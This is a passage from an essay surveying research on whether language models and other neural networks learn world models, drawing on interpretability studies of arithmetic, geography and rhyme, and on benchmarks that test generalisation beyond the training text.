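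They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was possible with the right information.

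Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. The formulas may not fully support this conclusion, because if the network's answers are poor, a program that looks for a formula will fit the errors, which vary from sample to sample. The results are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied five other laws.

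A smaller trial also shows a limit of the method. Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received a planet's path and ten values of the force, without being told that they were forces, and had to supply the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law in training, so a system that can state the law can still fail this test because it doesn't recognise that the law applies.

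Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the positions were turned into tokens. The network started with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it had to learn the order of all 7,000 intervals. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this order only roughly. In its internal representation, points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distances it needed to work out the force.

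They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from step to step until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding a little random noise to the positions during training fixed this. The networks then predicted better than ones that used tokens. When they could look back at 100 earlier positions, they still did not represent the force precisely. Instead, they had learned Kepler's description of an orbit as an ellipse, whose size and shape a linear probe could read off almost perfectly.

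Newton's law needs only two positions. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short time step, then

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) − GM r(now) Δt² / |r(now)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun, whose mass is M. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so a network given only two has to calculate something like the last term. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two points, it formed an internal representation of the force. The table shows how accurately (R²) linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

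| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points evens out the noise. If prediction is the only goal, fitting Kepler's ellipse may work better than computing Newton's force. Liu and colleagues think that only a network that had learned Newton's law could predict well in situations far from its training data, but they did not test this. They also used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, and did not edit the network's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions would change.

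An ellipse describes a whole orbit with a few numbers and correctly predicts positions that nobody has yet observed, so it meets Freeborn's standard for capturing a real regularity. But it can't be used to predict how the orbit would change if a second star passed by. The orbit experiments are more worrying than the Othello ones for a critic who wants to know whether a network has found the causes behind its data, because predicting legal moves in Othello requires knowing the state of most of the board.

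### Training for more than the next token

A different training objective might give a network a more consistent map than next-token prediction does. Teoh and colleagues tested this on the random taxi routes. They first repeated ordinary next-token training, with six passes through the data instead of one. Compression was 0.65, up from 0.50 in the original study, and 85 percent of routes remained valid under the heaviest detours, up from 74 percent. Part of the original inconsistency therefore probably came from stopping training too early.

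Their own method, in which the network also learns to predict its next internal state, raised compression to 0.71 and the survival rate to 95 percent. The reconstructed map still contained a few false streets, most of them short. Training the network to predict eight further tokens gave the same survival rate with no gain in compression (0.64). All these networks scored 100 percent for legal next turns, so that measure did not distinguish between them. In a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on web text, the method raised the average score on standard language tests only from 58.8 to 59.2 percent.

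Training a network to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it false shortcuts. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two paths, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. A network that learns only the next step learns that A leads to C. If it also has to predict two steps ahead, C and D become more alike to the network, because both lead to E. In this small example, that strengthened a connection from A to D that never occurs in the data. On larger artificial maps, the probability of such illegal shortcuts rose about fourfold or more when the network learned to predict four steps at once, though it remained around one in 10,000.

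Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to match the internal states it would reach along the real path. But the gains were small on the shortest taxi routes, where compression rose from 0.11 to at most 0.14 and the share of routes completed despite occasional detours rose from 69 to 73 percent. Even 30 passes through these data did not help much. Replacing the shortest routes with random ones had made a far larger difference than any of these changes to the training objective.

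The network's design can also matter. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used artificial worlds in which every action has conditions and effects. For example, you can walk through a door only if it is open, which depends on the last action that opened or closed it. They trained transformers to tell possible sequences of actions from impossible ones. A transformer with a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action learned the task almost perfectly, while transformers with standard attention failed on long sequences. The researchers could extract explicit lists of conditions and effects from the networks with modified attention, and ordinary planning software then used these lists to solve problems with new starting points and goals. The training data included labelled examples of impossible sequences, which a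 network trained only to continue text never receives.

Whether a network learns the rules of a world can also depend on whether its training data show every intermediate state. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds of 1,024 numbered states with rules such as "right" always undoing "left". If "left" leads from state 17 to state 402, then "right" must lead from 402 back to 17. They left some of these implied steps out of the training data and tested whether the networks could infer them. When the training sequences showed every intermediate state, the networks learned all the steps they saw but did no better than chance on the missing ones. When the sequences gave only the starting state and the actions, so that the networks had to keep track of the state themselves, accuracy on the missing steps averaged 96 percent across three kinds of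 rule.

This may help explain why Othello-GPT learned so much about the board. A list of moves never shows the position, so the network has to infer it from the moves. If each move had come with a picture of the board, the network could have predicted the next move from the latest picture and ignored the earlier moves.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they trained small language models further on family relations from the online database Wikidata, with the people renamed. The models learned almost nothing about who was whose grandparent from sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but reached 73 percent accuracy with sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They didn't learn to infer that Dana is Ines's child from either wording. Web text contains both wordings. In the artificial worlds, longer chains of inference were also harder. A transformer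 trained with two actions at a time got 95 percent of the missing steps right if they followed directly from what it had seen, but only 49 percent if it first had to infer another missing step. Training with four actions at a time raised the 49 percent to 95 percent.

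## What has been found inside models trained on web text

Web text has no game board whose known state researchers can compare with what is inside a large language model, so they study narrow subjects where they already know the facts, such as sums, dates and the positions of cities. Unlike people who study brains, they can read every number inside the network, change any of them and run the network again.

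### How researchers look inside a model

For each token, a transformer holds a list of several thousand numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of units called neurons processes each token's list separately.

Activation probes can read information from these numbers, as they did with the Othello board, but a probe may pick up a by-product of other processing that the model never uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, probes can read off the months arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6, and converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

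Interventions test whether a model uses a piece of information. One kind is activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and copy part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the model now answers 38 instead of 158, the copied part carries something the answer depends on. Researchers can also disable neurons by setting their activity to zero or to its average. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board were interventions too.

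Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the whole route from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

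For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. They drew these effects as arrows in a diagram, removed the weak links, and grouped features with similar meanings. The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they changed the corresponding activity in the real model and checked whether the output changed as they expected from the diagram.

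### Three accounts of how models add

Addition is a good test case because the right answer is always known, and a model could reach it by storing every sum, following a general procedure, or doing something in between.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active whenever the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. For "226 − 68 =", the correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest score because many neurons raise its score, though no single neuron picks it out.

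About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to a type of rule that a person would recognise. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

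On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the rules together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots from the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The rules built up gradually and were the main source of correct answers from the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, so they had not replaced an earlier method.

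Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third. They described something much more orderly. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. On the circle for 10, the numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 share a point because they have the same last digit. On the circle for 2, all even numbers are at one point and all odd numbers are at the opposite point. The line and circles together form a kind of helix.

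Adding on a circle means adding angles, just as a clock hand that moves forward 6 hours from twelve and then another 9 ends up at 3. For 36 + 59, it works like this:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
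| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful because small errors matter on the circle for 100. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. The circle for 2 puts those two numbers on the opposite side from 95, which makes them easy to exclude. Without such errors, the circle for 100 would be enough, together with the line to distinguish 95 from 195.

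To test whether the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, and replaced its activity for the first number with the closest activity their helix formula could produce. At the best layer, the replacement had 86 percent of the real activity's effect on the right answer's score. A smooth curve with the same number of terms but no circles had only 37 percent.

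They could not find the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they were unable to isolate this calculation. The helix was also a less complete description of what the models use for multiplication and division.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

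When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the tracing had found the same two paths in this prompt. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence in this dispute.

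### One adding mechanism for several tasks

The study of months by Feucht and colleagues helps to reconcile these accounts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums. For all four, the model combined the two inputs in the neurons of layer 18. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, the kind of error that circles alone can't rule out.

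The adding depends heavily on 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of those in that layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent when these were switched off, but only to 86 percent when all the other neurons in the layer were switched off instead.

The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle. On questions about time, the output of one neuron in the group for 5 depends on whether the starting hour is a multiple of five and whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. By itself, this neuron looks like one of the rules Nikankin and colleagues described. But the outputs of the whole group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle for 5, as one would expect from Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes the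 groups as solving small addition problems in parallel, one on each circle.

When asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong month. For questions of this kind that it got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum, here 30, in 63 percent of their attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, so its wrong answers understated its ability to add.

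Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 also became active in a list of academic references. The text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

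The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation ended. Neither text contained a plus sign, so a single adding ability helps with very different predictions.

### Is this a trick or an algorithm?

The same few neurons contribute to thousands of different sums, and to questions about months and hours, which rules out memorisation as the main explanation for the model's correct answers. Correct answers alone would not rule it out, because a model could easily store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

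The models do memorise small parts of the task, such as the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Children also learn this by heart, but in the school method they then carry the 1 and repeat the step in the next column, which works for numbers of any length. None of the three accounts of addition includes this repetition. The models find the whole answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger numbers, even below 100.

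People often use other methods when they add in their heads. Someone adding 36 and 59 might round 59 up to 60, get 96 and subtract 1. Someone checking a bill might estimate the total and look at the last digits. Combining an estimate with the correct last digit gives the exact sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are rather like the circles, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two repeat every hundred.

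"Bag of heuristics" can thus correctly describe what each neuron does, and "algorithm" what the same neurons do together. This is a real ability to add, within limits. Calling it a cheap trick seems wrong to me only in the sense that matters for Dennett, because the right answers do come with the ability they normally indicate.

We can't use a method that works for numbers up to a few hundred to predict how a model will handle numbers with twenty digits.

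How a model divides up the work may also depend on how good it is at arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) studied sums such as 143 + 81 and found that in models that add well, attention passes the numbers along and the neurons combine them. Models that add badly lacked this clear division of labour. The orderly mechanisms in the other studies may therefore be typical only of models that have learned the task properly.

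### Maps, facts and rhymes

Arithmetic is unusual because its rules are so simple. Other studies have looked for structure in what models learn about geography, history and language.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed tens of thousands of place names into Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to estimate latitude and longitude from the models' activations. With the largest model, the probe's estimates came close to the true coordinates for places around the world whose names were not used to train it (R² of about 0.91). Probes could also estimate when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

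Neighbouring towns often appear in the same documents, so the statistics of their names already contain a rough map, which a model could learn without anything like geographical reasoning. The researchers also trained the probe on true coordinates. When they left out every place in a country, the probe's estimates for that country became much worse, though they still tended to lie in roughly the right direction. The study is good evidence that the models' activity contains geographical information, but weaker evidence that the models use a map to answer questions.

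Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a model uses a simpler piece of geography. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when given a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced.

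The diagram also contained such a link, running from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. In this case, the model both reasoned about capitals and associated names, using the inference and the shortcut at the same time.

Another experiment tested the objection that a next-token predictor can't look ahead. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model moved towards "habit" and changed the words in the middle of the line to suit the new ending. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

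The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan. But the poems with planned words show that training a model to predict one token at a time can produce a mechanism that chooses a word several tokens in advance and leads up to it.

### Concepts shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to test whether its knowledge of each language was separate. In all three languages, the model combined the same representation of smallness with the same one for opposites, and a separate set of features determined the language of the answer. If the model had only learned which words follow which, its knowledge of French might have been quite separate from its knowledge of Chinese.

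The researchers could change each part independently. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They also compared paragraphs with their translations and found more shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

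The sharing is only partial. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three diagrams. English is also a kind of default. To replace opposites with synonyms, the researchers had to raise the new features to six times their normal activity.

Bender and Koller's octopus learned only which messages tend to follow which. The model has learned more than that, because it uses one representation for "small", "petit" and their Chinese equivalent, and can combine it with different operations. But that representation is still a relation between pieces of text, so it doesn't meet Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

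More recent work looks for concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* presented evidence that models hold a small, changing set of such concepts, which are neither copies of the input nor predictions of the next token. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside account of this research, discusses an experiment in which an intervention interfered with a model's ability to report or reason about the fact that a text was Spanish, but not with its automatic processing of the language. The same fact apparently affects the output by at least two routes, so a model might use it in one task and fail to use it in another.

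### Which documents shape an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answers by calculating how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more during training. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and five million documents from the pretraining data.

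They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the smaller model's most influential documents contained the answer 55 percent of the time. For mathematical questions, the figure was about 7 percent for the smaller model and zero for the larger one.

For the mathematical questions, a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents showed the method for calculating a slope, in a formula or in computer code. The answers to different factual questions, however, depended mostly on different documents.

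The five million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so the rest may have contained the answers. The influence scores are also approximations, and the mathematics was easy. But the pattern is what we would expect if the models had learned procedures from worked examples, as a pupil does, and would be surprising if they were retrieving stored answers. It also fits Christiano's suggestion that models gain some of their ability by copying steps that people have written down.

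### How much remains unexplained

Most of this evidence comes from cases where the methods worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their examples prove that certain mechanisms exist but can't show how common they are, and mechanisms that are easy to trace may well be tidier than the rest.

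The substitute model is another source of error. It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. In the experiment on opposites, the method couldn't trace part of the crucial link between "opposite" and "large" because that part ran through attention.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change may push a model into a state it never reaches on its own. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual size to change the answers to questions about months, which suggests that the circles are only part of what the model relies on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise had corrupted the readings of the original tool for detecting unspoken concepts, and they built a version that picks up intermediate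 steps more reliably.

Researchers also tend to find the kinds of structure they look for, whether they sort neurons into rules or fit circles. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of rule by what people can recognise. Testing the same neurons with both methods is therefore very useful.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining the mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

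Cammarata's informal research essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. His working hypothesis is that they can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this with evidence that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active.

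Even a correct description of every neuron would not show whether a language model has learned a bag of heuristics or a consistent model, because that depends on how the neurons work together. The neuron that depends on multiples of five looked like an isolated rule until Feucht and colleagues worked out what its whole group computes. Nobody yet knows how the neurons work together for most of what a language model can do.

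## How far the ability extends beyond the training text

Researchers can find out where a model's abilities stop by giving it problems that its training text doesn't cover, even if they don't know how its neurons work together. A model that depends on familiar text should do badly on these problems, just as a pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam will do badly on this year's.

The table gives one example of each of the four main kinds of test.

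| Kind of test | Example | Likely answer from familiarity alone | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered problem | Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers? | They weigh the same | The feathers |
| Changed rule | What is 46 + 37 in base nine? | 83 | 84 |
| Applying a concept | Define an ABAB rhyme scheme, then supply the last word of a verse that follows it | A word that makes sense but doesn't rhyme | A word that rhymes with the second line |
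| New kind of task | Win a video game that comes without instructions | None | Work out the rules and the goal, then win |

### Making sure the questions are new

A test of this kind shows little if the training data contained the questions or close copies of them. Such contamination made the high scores on the Winograd schemas hard to interpret. Test makers usually guard against it by writing new questions and keeping some secret. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), who present the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that they keep a further set private. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably trained on the public ones.

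Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from training on them, but once a few examples are public, a developer can write thousands of similar questions and train a model on those.

A stricter control is to choose all the training data. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the verb comes right after its subject, as in "the keys are". Such text fits two rules equally well, that the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the first rule gives "are" and the second gives "is". The models predicted "are", so they had learned the rule that works beyond their training text. This is clear evidence for the defender, but only about grammar and small models. Retraining a large commercial model to test one rule would cost far too much.

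### Altered versions of familiar problems

A well-known puzzle is whether a kilogram of steel weighs more than a kilogram of feathers, and many web pages explain that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail variations on this puzzle.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues altered many school arithmetic problems. In one version, they added a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Such details lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points for the least affected model and about 65 for the most affected.

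Numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so "use every number" is a good rule for them, just as "walk if it's near" is a good rule for errands. The result therefore fits the critic's description. But children follow the same rule. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and many pupils added up the animals. Those children could add, but they relied too much on what they had learned about how school problems usually work.

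McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is itself probable text. One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people on web forums use to hide spoilers, than with shifts that hardly anyone uses.

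Remembered sentences would not have helped decode the improbable messages, and a model that simply followed the procedure would have done equally well on both kinds. GPT-4 apparently understood the procedure poorly and filled the gaps by guessing what people usually write. Human codebreakers also guess this way, but they can decode an improbable message if they work carefully. In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers, did much better on rare versions of such tasks but still favoured probable answers.

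In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested whether models could use a fact in both directions. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often could not identify her son. This fact appears on the web much more often in the first order. The failure, which Detkov and Thomson later also found with family relations, suggests that training had stored the fact as a link between pieces of text, usable in one direction.

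The models had no trouble reversing the relation when the sentence was in the prompt, so the weakness was in recalling facts, not in understanding what a mother is. People have a milder form of this weakness. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models make far fewer of these mistakes, but the car wash question showed that most of them could still fall for an altered problem in early 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the latest models fail at things most people find easy. Its questions are new, and only about a fifth of them are public. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest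 Questions*). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

The five best of 18 models answered correctly on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently over repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

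A critic would expect this from a large collection of narrow rules, since a small change in a question can make a different rule apply. But rare errors add up quickly even in a system that has the ability. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). All five models solved every family on at least some tries, so they had some way of reaching the answer but did not always use it successfully.

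The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd in a system with such advanced abilities.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less there than with text and symbols. If that share also holds for the top five, their other mistakes amount to about one answer in a hundred. A model may miscount mugs because its image component is poor, as in Smith's test with the possum, and still have an accurate concept of a mug. The exam is therefore better evidence about how far to trust these systems than about whether predicting text gives them a model of the world.

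### Changing the rules

Altering a problem leaves the method for solving it unchanged. Researchers can also change a rule that people assume in almost everything they write. In base nine, for example, you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 37, you add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. You write 4 and carry 1, and then 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 84. Anyone who understands how carrying works can do this, though most people will need to write it out.

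In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues compared models on eleven tasks, each in its ordinary form and with a changed rule. The changes included arithmetic in other bases, a programming language that counts positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models could usually do some of the changed tasks, but consistently did worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much worse in base nine.

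The circles that models use for addition may help explain this. They repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits base ten, but the last digit in base nine repeats every nine numbers. A model that adds only with these circles would have to convert the numbers to base ten, add them, and convert the result back. It can do this if it writes out the steps, but probably not in a single pass. Such a model can add, but its ability depends on the number system used in its training text.

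Human reasoning also depends on familiar content. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." It is invalid, since cows also need water and are not flowers. People often accept it anyway because they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same effect on several reasoning tasks, and that the models tend to be less confident on problems that take people longer.

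One study they cite also looked inside models and found that a model can form a general mechanism for such arguments, whatever their subject, but that its knowledge of the world can override this mechanism when the two conflict. So a model that gives a wrong answer about roses may still have the general rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly used both an inference and a direct association to get from Dallas to Austin. Both routes led to the right answer there, whereas tests with changed rules are designed so that the two give different answers.

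Humanity's First Exam comes closest to testing ability beyond the training text with eight families of questions that require manipulating symbols by strict rules, regardless of what the symbols mean, and 13 that require following an instruction that goes against what the model would naturally write. These questions all use text alone, and few of the leading models' errors seem to come from text, so the models must answer most of them correctly. But the questions are mostly small departures from normal practice. The exam has only two families about causes and hypothetical situations, too few to show how well models reason in a world with different rules.

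### Defining a concept and applying it

A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can usually also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, including Vafa, who led the taxi study, tested whether this is also true of models. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

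GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o correctly answered no. A person who understood the explanation would be unlikely to give that combination of answers.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, or edit one. The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The recognition scale runs from 0 for perfect answers to 1 for guessing, so 0.55 means about 28 percent of the yes-or-no answers were wrong.

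This directly challenges the logic of quick probes. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only so many ways, and a good exam covers them. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, the same few questions prove much less. GPT-4o could give the definition but couldn't use it reliably, much as Great Falls had the orchestra and the dumplings without the rest of the city.

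The defender can point out that one more question exposed the failure, and that Dennett's interrogator was free to ask for a verse as well as a definition. It is also unclear whether the models lacked the concept or failed to apply it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same generation, could plan a rhyme in advance but did not clearly do so in every poem. The models in the Potemkin study are now several generations old, so its rates may not apply to current models.

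### Games without instructions

The tests described so far all vary something that people have written about. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle tests, gives the player a simple turn-based video game with no information about how it works. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that people can solve all the games. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

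When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results published in December. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
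| Best models in March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness did account for the 37-point difference, since the model was the same. But as ARC Prize describes it, the harness adds no information about the games and only lets the model keep more of its own reasoning. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also struggle with a game whose rules emerge gradually. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an earlier example. In one game, no leading model had got past the first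 level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain and condense its reasoning.

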